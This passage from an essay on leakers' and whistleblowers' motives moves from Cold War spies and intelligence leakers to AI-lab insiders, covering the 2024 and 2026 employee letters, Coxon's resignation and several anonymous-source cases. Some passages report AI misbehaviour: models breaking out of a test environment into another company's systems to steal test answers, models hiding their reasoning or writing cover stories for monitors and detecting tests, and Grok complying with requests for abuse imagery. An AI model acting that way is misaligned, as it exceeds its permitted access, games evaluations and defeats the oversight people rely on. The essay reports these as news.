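The other cases are weaker examples of acts of conscience. Lawrence Franklin, a Pentagon analyst who thought Washington was underestimating Iran, passed secrets to two pro-Israel lobbyists and asked one to recommend him for a job at the National Security Council. Stephen Kim, a State Department contractor, told a Fox News reporter how the CIA expected North Korea to react to United Nations sanctions. He later told the FBI that the reporter had "exploited my vanity", and he signed a statement that he was not a whistleblower. Donald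 Sachtleben, an FBI bomb technician, told a reporter he knew about a foiled bomb plot and does not seem to have been protesting anything.

John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer, pleaded guilty to identifying a covert agent. He had earlier confirmed on television that the agency used waterboarding, and partly defended the practice. Herbig writes that Kiriakou became a firm opponent of torture only after protesters took up his case. Kiriakou says the government investigated him because he had blown the whistle. His changing position shows why an explanation given before an arrest is usually better evidence of motive than one given in prison.

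Herbig counted only convicted people, so "five out of seven" can't be read as a rate. She left out Snowden, who has never stood trial, and Thomas Drake, the NSA official, because prosecutors dropped the espionage charges against him and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. She wrongly states in a note that the government did not prosecute Ellsberg. It did, but his trial collapsed, so he would have been left out anyway. The study therefore omits some of the people with the strongest claims to have acted on conscience, as well as the thousands of officials who leaked for advantage and were never charged.

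### Leaking to impress friends

Jack Teixeira leaked on a large scale without contacting a reporter or a foreign government. He maintained computers for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard and held a Top Secret clearance. From about January 2022 he shared classified material on Discord, a chat platform. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*, he ran hundreds of searches that had nothing to do with his job. He began by typing out what he had read, and also posted images of hundreds of documents, some about troop movements in Ukraine. His superiors twice warned him about his interest in intelligence reports, but he carried on. Shortly before his arrest in April 2023, he destroyed devices and urged his online friends to delete what they had.

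An FBI agent said Teixeira had given three reasons for his leak: to boost his ego, to impress his anonymous friends and to set the record straight about the invasion of Ukraine (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2024, *Air National Guardsman Teixeira Gets 15 Years for ‘Exceptionally Grave’ Leak*). In an interview from prison, he put more emphasis on the third, saying he had wanted to "educate the people" and would leak again (Fonseca, 2025, *Teixeira says he would leak military secrets again*).

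Teixeira had told the FBI something like the public-interest reason, so it was not wholly an afterthought, but it explains little of what he did. Someone who wanted to inform the public would be unlikely to have shared the documents only with online acquaintances for months, or to have posted secrets on so many unrelated subjects. Hess's ego leak fits much better. Hess was thinking of officials who like to seem important to journalists, but a low-ranking technician can now get the same satisfaction from a chat group.

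### Conscience in nuclear weapons programmes

Scientists and technicians who worked on nuclear weapons had unusually strong moral reasons to object to secrecy, and they responded in very different ways. Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and Communist who had fled the Nazis to Britain. He began passing secrets to Soviet intelligence in 1941, soon after joining the British bomb project. In 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, and the next year he gave his courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. When he confessed in 1950, he said he had trusted Soviet policy completely and believed the Western allies were letting Germany and Russia fight each other to the death. A British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

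Theodore Hall, an American physicist at Los Alamos, was about 19 when he went to New York on leave in late 1944 and offered the Soviet Union information about the bomb. He feared what the United States might do if it alone had such a weapon, especially if a post-war depression brought fascism to power. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but its main evidence came from decoded Soviet cables that the government wanted to keep secret, and prosecutors never charged him. In a 1997 statement, Hall admitted that he had been immature and badly mistaken about the Soviet state, but he still thought he had been right to fear an American monopoly.

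Neither Fuchs nor Hall spied to get rich. Both seem to have believed that keeping quiet would be wrong, which is the standard for a conscience-driven disclosure. But they gave the secrets to Stalin's government, and the public learned nothing from them. Handing secrets to a foreign power is therefore not proof of greed or malice, though it makes the act much harder to justify. Sincerity is also no guarantee of good judgment, since Hall risked his life for a belief about Soviet rule that he later rejected.

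Joseph Rotblat had similar doubts at Los Alamos but did not leak. He was a Polish physicist on the British team who had joined because he feared Hitler would get the bomb first. He later recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, say over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When Rotblat learned late that year that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, he asked to leave. Security officers suspected him of planning to join the Russians. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, and the official explanation was that he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland.

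Rotblat published his full account only in 1985, so much of the evidence for his motives is his own memory of events four decades earlier. His later life supports that account. He turned to medical physics, campaigned against nuclear weapons for the rest of his life and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. He kept the secrets, so a count of leaks would leave him out, along with everyone else whose conscience led them to refuse the work, resign or say nothing.

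Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Dimona, Israel's secret nuclear site, chose to go public with what he knew. He took dozens of photographs there before losing his job in 1985, and the next year he gave them to the *Sunday Times* in London. Experts who studied his evidence concluded that Israel had built far more warheads than outsiders had thought. Before the story appeared in October 1986, an Israeli agent lured him to Rome, where others drugged him and took him to Israel by sea. A court convicted him of treason and espionage, and he served 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement.

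Vanunu said that Israelis had a right to know what their government was building. He had lost his job and might also have felt resentment, but giving the pictures to a newspaper fits his stated reason. The Israeli court still treated him as a spy. Anyone who used the charges to count motives would group him with Fuchs, who wanted only one government to have his secret, not the public.

### Counting famous whistleblowers

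A sample of whistleblowers gives a much more flattering picture than a sample of convicts. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied why people report wrongdoing, to help governments design an office to receive reports about AI companies. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Slightly more than half involved companies and 43% involved governments, and intelligence was the most common field. The sample includes Manning and Reality Winner.

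Each case took between 90 minutes and three hours to research. Beri and Baker used interviews, preferably with the whistleblower, along with reports from established newspapers and academic work where it existed. Because whistleblowers have an interest in sounding noble, they compared several people's accounts and looked at what colleagues who stayed silent stood to gain or lose. They recorded each motive as present or absent, or as unclear where the evidence was thin, and published the evidence for each decision.

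| Motive | Present | Absent | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 26 | 0 | 4 |
| Grudge | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Financial | 8 | 22 | 0 |
| Protection or anonymity | 8 | 19 | 3 |
| Social status | 1 | 19 | 10 |

At least 87% of the whistleblowers had a moral motive, at least 33% had a grudge and 27% had a financial motive. Financial motives include hoping for an outside reward and expecting a benefit from one's own organisation. Only four people used a legal process that could have paid them, so the low figure for financial motives partly reflects a lack of opportunity. Money could have been the only motive in just one case, that of Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud.

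Most of these people also had reasons to keep quiet. At least 43% feared retaliation, at least 40% doubted that anyone would act, and at least 47% worried about the social consequences. Employers or others did retaliate in 57–67% of cases. Half of the whistleblowers first complained inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually went outside it. That fits people who wanted a problem fixed and found that nobody inside would fix it, although someone with a grudge might do the same.

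Beri and Baker's 87% includes everyone with a moral motive, even if another motive was stronger. They could confirm that the moral motive was the only one for just 7% of the sample, though the true figure could be as high as 37%. The share who acted mainly from conscience could therefore be anywhere from 7% to 87%.

A larger problem is how people get onto such lists. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample of 30 is small and contains only successful, well-known cases. They point out that an earlier study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers also found integrity, justice and altruism to be the leading motives, even though those people could collect a share of any money the government recovered. That finding is useful evidence about whistleblowers but provides little evidence about leakers in general, because the pharmaceutical study also began with people who had reported wrongdoing.

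Someone who exposes a serious abuse is far more likely to become a celebrated whistleblower than someone who leaks to flatter a reporter or undermine a rival. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 officials leak and 50 of them act from conscience. If ten of those 50 end up on a list of famous whistleblowers, along with two of the other 950, then 83% of the people on the list acted from conscience, compared with 5% of all the leakers. Careful research into the motives of the people on the list cannot correct this, because the other 988 leakers are missing from it.

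Taking more names from the same lists would not help either. Measuring the real rate would require a sample of all leaks, including those whose sources nobody identified, and the leakers would have to give honest reasons. The Kennedy School survey came closest, since it began with officials in a position to leak rather than with people who had been caught or admired. Pozen knew of no other survey of American officials about leaking, and this one is now about forty years old.

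## What did the right-to-warn signatories and departing safety researchers disclose, and why?

The AI insiders who most plausibly acted from conscience have revealed few secrets. The safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 mostly offered opinions about the company, and the thirteen people who signed an open letter that June asked for permission to say more. In the clearest leak that spring, unnamed people gave a reporter the contracts OpenAI had used to keep departing staff quiet.

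### OpenAI's exit agreements

William Saunders resigned in February 2024 from OpenAI's superalignment team, which was looking for ways for people to control AI systems much smarter than themselves. He announced his departure online without giving a reason, and replied "no comment" when asked for one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left by mid-April, saying he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

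In mid-May the superalignment team lost both its leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who was also a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist. Sutskever said he was confident the company would build AGI safely, and he did not publicly attribute his departure to safety concerns.

Leike disclosed at least one fact about OpenAI's conduct under his own name. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI*, Leike wrote that the company had lost its way on safety, left his team short of resources and broken a public promise to give it computing power. Most of his complaint was opinion, but only insiders could know whether the team was getting the computing power OpenAI had promised. Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledged that there was much work to do.

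*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half the staff who once worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by August. The estimate does not measure why they left, and some, like Sutskever, may have given no safety reason.

The agreements that made departing staff choose between criticising OpenAI and keeping their vested equity became public within days of the May departures. Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, wrote that she had seen the document. In a passage that the programmer Willison quotes, she added that anyone who signed would break the agreement merely by acknowledging that it existed, and could then lose the equity. Business Insider reported that a California employment lawyer called the threat "egregious and unusual". The terms may explain Saunders's "no comment".

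Altman apologised almost at once. In a statement reproduced in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should never have been in its paperwork and that he had not known about it. Vox then published leaked company papers that made his claim not to have known harder to believe. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that Altman and other senior executives had signed documents that put former employees' equity at risk, though a signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause. Within a week of Piper's first story, OpenAI wrote to former staff that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and that it would release them from existing non-disparagement terms.

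Whoever gave Vox the papers was leaking, because the agreement forbade staff even to mention that it existed. The leak exposed no research and embarrassed mainly OpenAI's management. The sources had a good public-interest reason to act, but some may also have wanted to protect their own shares. Because they stayed anonymous, nobody can tell which motive mattered more.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo had refused to sign before any of this became public, putting at risk equity worth about $2 million. He estimated that the equity made up 85% of his family's net worth, and clarified when asked that this total included the equity.

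His refusal left him free to criticise OpenAI but not to reveal secrets, because he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined. He told readers online that he wasn't sure yet what he would want to say, that he was a bit scared of media attention, and that he didn't know whether the sacrifice had been worth it.

Kokotajlo's refusal to sign is better evidence of motive than most financial sacrifices. People who quit a technology company usually forfeit their unvested shares, whatever their reason for leaving. Kokotajlo had already earned his shares and could have kept them by signing and staying quiet. All he stood to gain by refusing was the right to speak. If OpenAI kept its later promise, he lost nothing, but he could not have counted on that in April.

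### The letter of 4 June 2024

Kokotajlo, Saunders and eleven others then published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues. Seven of the thirteen signed by name and six anonymously. Eleven were current or former OpenAI staff, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Five still worked at a frontier lab. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed by name, but the other four, all at OpenAI, signed anonymously, less than two weeks after the company had promised to drop its ban on criticism.

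The right-to-warn signatories argued that AI companies know a lot about the dangers of their systems and the adequacy of their safeguards, but have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell the public. Employees are among the few people who could hold the companies to account, yet confidentiality agreements stop them from raising concerns with anyone outside the company. Ordinary whistleblower law gives them too little protection because it focuses on illegal acts, and many AI risks are not yet regulated. The eminent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

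It asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
2. They would provide an anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
3. They would support open criticism, and let staff raise concerns with those bodies or with the public, so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property stayed protected.
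4. They would not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had announced a new Safety and Security Committee a week earlier, but it was not the independent body the signatories wanted. VentureBeat noted that many of the committee's members already sat on the company's board.

Only the fourth principle would protect a leak, and the signatories attached conditions to it. They accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and that staff should use the anonymous process first once a company had an adequate one. Until then, they wanted staff to remain free to go to the public. Ellsberg followed a similar order, trying senators before newspapers.

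The third principle's exception for trade secrets could cancel much of what the principle grants. A lab could plausibly claim that almost any training method or unpublished test result is valuable because it is secret. The signatories did not say who should decide whether a fact about danger is also a trade secret. They also did not repeat the exception in the fourth principle, so it is unclear whether an employee who had exhausted every other route could reveal a trade secret.

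The right-to-warn letter disclosed no confidential facts. The signatories wrote that companies hold substantial non-public information about risk, but revealed none of it. They complained about confidentiality agreements, but Vox had already described OpenAI's. They were asking for permission to disclose, so the letter was not a leak. It was whistleblowing only in a limited sense, because the one practice it reported was the silencing of staff.

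### What signatories said for themselves

Some signatories said more when they spoke individually. Kokotajlo told the *New York Times* that OpenAI was racing recklessly to be the first to build AGI. He also said he had heard that Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India before a safety board it shared with OpenAI had approved the test.

Jacob Hilton, who left OpenAI in 2023, wrote that he signed a non-disparagement agreement only to keep his vested equity. His case shows why former employees' silence is poor evidence that they had no complaints.

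Saunders told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that he had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to make responsible decisions about AGI on its own. He added that for long periods, weaknesses in the company's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. This second disclosure comes closer to classic whistleblowing than anything in the letter, because he reported a specific security failing to people with the power to investigate it, without explaining how to exploit it.

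### Objections to the 2024 letter

Critics complained that the letter named no concrete incident. The signatories could answer that anyone who described a confidential incident would have committed the breach they were asking companies to forgive. Kokotajlo and Saunders also described incidents elsewhere. But the complaint is partly fair, because the letter's readers had to trust that insiders knew something alarming. Kokotajlo's remark that he wasn't sure what he would want to say suggests that he was protecting his freedom to speak later rather than withholding one particular secret.

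Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected to the fourth principle. He argued that product teams would stop including safety staff in sensitive discussions if they thought those staff might publish what they heard whenever they felt morally obliged to. That would be a serious problem, since safety researchers cannot assess plans they aren't told about. The signatories' condition that other processes must fail first partly addresses this objection, but the employee who wants to speak would often be the one deciding whether those processes had failed.

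Another suspicion, which has some basis, is that the signatories belonged to one ideological circle and stood to gain within it. When Kokotajlo's refusal became known, readers of a forum popular with people who worry about AI catastrophe called it a public service and discussed raising money to compensate him. One argued that signing a non-disparagement agreement with a major AI company should probably disqualify someone from leadership in AI safety, which would make refusing to sign a good career move in that field. Kokotajlo later became a prominent forecaster of AI's future. Leike moved to Anthropic, a competitor that presents itself as the more careful company.

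But the offers came after Kokotajlo had refused, and he told the readers not to worry about his family. Shared beliefs are also to be expected among people who act from conviction. Ellsberg traced his decision to a pacifist conference, and that doesn't make him insincere. The overlap matters more for judging whether the warnings are right, because thirteen people who learned the same arguments from one another don't hold thirteen independent opinions.

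### "Pacing the Frontier"

Researchers continued to resign over safety after 2024, often giving little detail. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, left with a letter warning that the world was "in peril". In *Doom and Gloom*, Landymore found the letter painfully short of specifics.

In July 2026, far more current staff spoke up together than before. "Pacing the Frontier" asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories did not yet ask any company to slow down. They feared that AI systems would soon do much of the work of designing their successors, and that progress would then become too fast for anyone to understand or control. No company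 or country wants to slow down alone, because its rivals would pull ahead.

The statement appeared shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and then into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Because OpenAI had disclosed this itself, the signatories didn't need a leaker to show that something had gone wrong.

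The table compares the two letters. The 2026 figures come from akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an unofficial copy of the list made on the day of publication.

| | Right to warn, June 2024 | Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 13 | 1,134 |
| Anonymous | 6 (46%) | 267 (24%) |
| Who signed | 5 current and 8 former employees | Current employees, with few if any exceptions |
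| Addressed to | AI companies | The US government |
| Senior executives who signed | None | Anthropic's chief executive; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI |

By 2 August the total had reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes an estimate based on LinkedIn headcounts that put support at about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

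OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed "Pacing the Frontier", so signing it was hardly an act of dissent. An employee who signs what the chief executive has signed takes little risk. A signature is therefore weak evidence of conscience, but it is not evidence of insincerity. The 267 people who withheld their names may have thought signing was risky or simply disliked publicity.

Some of the 70 public comments on the list give more detail. Swante Scholz of Google wrote that he worried his own company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called the industry's attempt to build things smarter than humans, without knowing how to control them, "insane and suicidal". Both gave their names while criticising work their employers were doing at the time. Achiam also signed, adding that he hoped the new tools would not be excessive.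 The list also includes three of the seven people who signed openly in 2024: Nanda at Google, and Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, both now listed at Anthropic.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns against building superintelligent AI, thought the statement far too mild. He objected that it opened with AI's potential benefits when experts were arguing over how likely the technology was to destroy civilisation. He also thought "emerging risks" was so vague that the public could picture today's security failures while signatories had human extinction in mind. The blogger thezvi agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate and defended it as necessary to get so many signatures. But because of that ambiguity, a signature doesn't show how dangerous the signatory privately thought AI was.

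### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon is on the list as an Anthropic employee. He resigned on 8 September 2026, six weeks after the list appeared, and posted his reasons on X. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that improves itself. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

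Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, and that he had heard the same people, whom he did not name, express fear in private. This was the closest he came to revealing an inside fact. He released no documents and described no hidden incident.

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that two of Coxon's colleagues promptly backed him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed the company was trying its best but said it did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads work there on supervising advanced AI, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried. With their statements, readers no longer had to rely on one departing researcher's account of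 what people said in private.

In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. Yet in his post he said neither company was acting responsibly. The two statements are compatible if he thinks the race itself is irresponsible, and a passage quoted by TechSpot supports that reading. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed the stakes, whereas people at Anthropic understood them well but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He expected competitive pressure to make companies cut corners, and he was alarmed that models were becoming harder to monitor and could often detect when they were being tested.

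Coxon was therefore protesting a strategy that Anthropic pursues openly. His closest counterpart among the people who handled state secrets is Joseph Rotblat, who left the atomic bomb project and kept its secrets. Unlike Coxon, who could publish his reason for leaving, Rotblat had to hide his even from his colleagues.

Coxon left after four months, two months before his Anthropic equity would have started to vest. He told Axios that he had nothing left to gain from raising the company's valuation. He could have waited, so the sacrifice was real, but it differs from Kokotajlo's because Coxon gave up shares he had not yet earned and would have lost them even if he had left quietly. He also still owns equity in OpenAI.

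That stake matters because the most common charge against such warnings is that they advertise the product, since a machine that might end humanity sounds powerful enough to attract investors. Critics also suspect the leading companies of inviting regulations that only they could afford to follow. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people took Hubinger's post as either a public-relations disaster or calculated "fear marketing", weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion.

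According to the same article, influential figures had been giving similar odds for years. Hinton had put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10–20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had spoken in 2025 of a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". So nobody invented the fear for the share sale, although a company may still find it useful. The marketing theory is a weak explanation of individual motives, because Coxon had no Anthropic shares and Hubinger was telling potential investors that his employer did not know how to control what it was trying to build.

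However, sincere warnings can be inaccurate. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. Axios took the 2026 warnings seriously but conceded that they were too vague to check, which was also the main complaint about the 2024 letter. Questions at a public hearing can at least test such claims. According to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), Coxon was due to testify before the New York City Council on 5 October at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin, who had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward.

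### When current staff can object openly

In 2024, four of the five signatories still working at a lab hid their names. Two years later, about three-quarters of a much larger group signed openly, and senior researchers publicly agreed with a colleague who had just denounced their employer. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) attributes this confidence partly to the labour market. The best researchers are so scarce that some have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and companies let them post fairly freely about the AI race. Most AI lab employees lack this bargaining power, as Snowden did when he was an NSA contractor.

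Internal objections sometimes seem to work. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees told Curi that they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers. OpenAI recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. The company says that what it sees in its own technology ultimately drives its positions. Executives also had other reasons to change course, as the public was turning against AI and some regulation looked inevitable.

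Now that people dissent openly, speaking out is less risky than it was, so it is weaker evidence of deep conviction. But colleagues can also confirm or contradict a claim under their own names, as Hubinger and Marks did for Coxon. No official did that for Snowden's claim that he had raised his concerns inside the NSA.

It also removes one reason to leak. A researcher who only wants the public to know that people inside are frightened can now say so without revealing anything confidential. But someone who wants to prove the fear is justified may need to show a test result or an incident report, and those remain secret. Curi treats OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers on 1 October 2026 as a sign of how much dissent the company will tolerate. If OpenAI is right that they mishandled sensitive information, it was enforcing limits on what researchers could share, and its researchers remained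 free to say in public that AI might kill everyone.

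## What else leaks from AI labs, and from what motives?

The best-documented thefts from AI labs were committed for money. Much more often, an unnamed person talks to a reporter, and outsiders can usually only guess why. Some of these sources have described harm to children or rushed safety tests, and conscience is a natural explanation. Others have passed on news of a late product or a quarrel among executives. People leak that kind of news for every reason on Hess's list.

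### Sixteen anonymous cases

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which helps AI insiders who want to raise concerns, tracked 30 anonymous cases between March 2025 and February 2026. Its *Anonymous Sources* summarises the sixteen it considered related to AI safety. They come from a wider search that found more than 70 whistleblowing cases in AI and technology, according to AIWI's *Case Studies*. AIWI worked from news reports and other public material and did not ask the companies to corroborate anything. Seven of the sixteen cases concern OpenAI, six xAI, two Meta and one Anthropic, although AIWI's own summary lists six for OpenAI and five for xAI.

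Seven of the cases are mainly about safety or harm to the public. In April 2025 eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said the company had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days, and had tested earlier versions instead of the ones it released. That August an anonymous Meta employee was the source for a Reuters story about a 200-page internal policy that let chatbots hold "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was real and revised it.

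The largest group of sources was at xAI. More than 30 current and former workers who labelled data for Grok, xAI's chatbot, told Business Insider that users had asked it for child sexual abuse material and that it had sometimes complied. The company made no reports to the American clearing house for such material in 2024. In February 2026 more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and its sister company X gave the *Washington Post* internal documents and said safety staff had repeatedly warned managers that the companies' tools could produce such images. The other three cases concern OpenAI's reluctance to publish research on AI's economic harms, its closure of its Mission Alignment team, and an xAI employee's tampering with Grok's instructions.

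Another four cases are mostly about business or leadership, such as delays to OpenAI's data-centre project, Stargate. In four more, at least some of the sources were outside the labs. Federal employees described how officials used Grok to monitor staff, and a former Pentagon official criticised an xAI contract. Pentagon officials were among the sources on a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, and leaders of non-profits complained on the record about OpenAI's subpoenas. The last case is about a tool that OpenAI built to trace leaks.

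Conscience is a good explanation for the reports about children. Thirty people are unlikely to share one personal grudge, although bad working conditions can embitter a whole workforce. One xAI worker quit because there were so many of these requests. The best sign of conscience in the collection comes from the February 2026 case, in which safety staff had complained to managers first. But nobody outside the *Post* can tell whether those staff were also its sources.

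AIWI went further when it announced the collection, writing that in each of five cases it picked out, the internal channels were missing, inadequate or part of the problem. That may be right, but AIWI supports whistleblowers and did not hear the companies' side. It also says that anonymous cases in a single year outnumbered the named ones it had documented across nearly a decade. It had published only six named cases by then and planned to add more, so the comparison partly reflects which cases it had documented so far.

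### The Axios report of November 2026

On 24 November 2026 Axios published *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the report, many employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could ever be safe to release. The sources said these models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

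The most specific claim was about monitorability, or how well people can follow what an AI model is doing by reading its written reasoning. Researchers had relied on that reasoning to catch a model breaking rules, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a "cover story" to satisfy the people checking it. Employees with direct knowledge also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

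OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

Many of these sources plausibly spoke from conscience, because Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks had already expressed similar fears under their own names. Other explanations also fit. For example, the companies were arguing over whether to release such models, keep them for internal use or stop training them, and people who are losing an argument at work can take it to the press. Hess would call that a policy leak.

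A story about astonishing unreleased models could also please investors, although the claim that nobody can control them seems unlikely to help sell them. The heads of both companies were publicly calling for limits on the pace of AI development, so some of the sources may have had their employers' approval, though nothing in the report suggests that the companies planted the story.

### What anonymity conceals

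When a story relies on an anonymous source, readers lack most of the evidence that outsiders use to judge motive. They cannot learn what the source stood to gain or lose, or whether the source complained to a manager first.

The reporter often knows these things but can't print them. If a newspaper said its source had recently lost a promotion or was about to join a competitor, colleagues might identify the source. The standard phrase "people familiar with the matter" can refer to an engineer, a board member, an investor or an official negotiating against the company. The Pentagon officials who discussed Anthropic worked for a customer that wanted the company to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. They may have thought the public should know about the dispute, but publicity also put pressure on Anthropic.

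Readers can trust a corroborated leak without knowing why its sources talked. AIWI notes that METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models, corroborated the account of OpenAI's shortened evaluations, and Meta confirmed that its chatbot policy existed. Additional sources make a claim more credible but the motive behind it harder to state, because two dozen people may each have a different reason for talking.

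### Theft for private gain

The motive of Linwei Ding, the Google engineer, is much clearer because prosecutors had to present evidence of it at trial. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than two thousand pages about Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal account. Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was setting up one of his own. The Department of Justice said he told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

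The Wire China (2026), whose reporter attended the trial, described Ding pitching his company in Beijing in November 2023 at an event run by the investment firm MiraclePlus. He hoped to become a successful entrepreneur. He downloaded the files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned from Google that winter. His lawyers, who did not present him as a whistleblower, argued that the documents were not legally trade secrets and that prosecutors were turning a company's employee rules into criminal law, as Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reported.

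The jury convicted Ding of theft and of economic espionage, which requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. On 20 August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts for lack of evidence of that intent or knowledge and let the seven theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

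Prosecutors had relied partly on Ding's application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China build world-class computing power. Patriotism could explain that promise, but so could the hope of official support for his business. Judge Chhabria thought the evidence suggested only that in late 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). He saw no sign that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in that government.

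On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his company, MiraclePlus and three MiraclePlus funds and affiliates, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The sanctions law covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from major thefts of American trade secrets, so it did not require the link to Beijing that prosecutors had failed to prove. We can be about as sure that Ding acted for private gain as we can be of any motive in the AI industry.

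xAI's claims against former staff are less settled. In August 2025 the company sued Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers, alleging that he had copied confidential files about Grok after accepting a job at OpenAI and selling about $7 million of xAI shares. If that is true, it looks like private gain, but a complaint gives only one side's account. In September xAI sued OpenAI too, accusing it of hiring xAI employees to get at their secrets. OpenAI denied this and called the suit harassment by xAI's owner, Elon Musk, who was already suing OpenAI over its change from a non-profit. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the first version of the complaint against OpenAI because it did not describe misconduct by OpenAI itself, though she let xAI try again.

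Trading is another way to profit from a secret. Wired reported in early 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information in connection with prediction markets, where people bet on events such as the date of a product launch. The motive is fairly clear if the company's finding is right, but no court tested that finding. Someone can also bet on a secret without telling anyone, which is misuse of information rather than a leak.

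### The recording device at OpenAI

On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Its contents were encrypted. On 9 October, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Security footage had shown him near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to enter it, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

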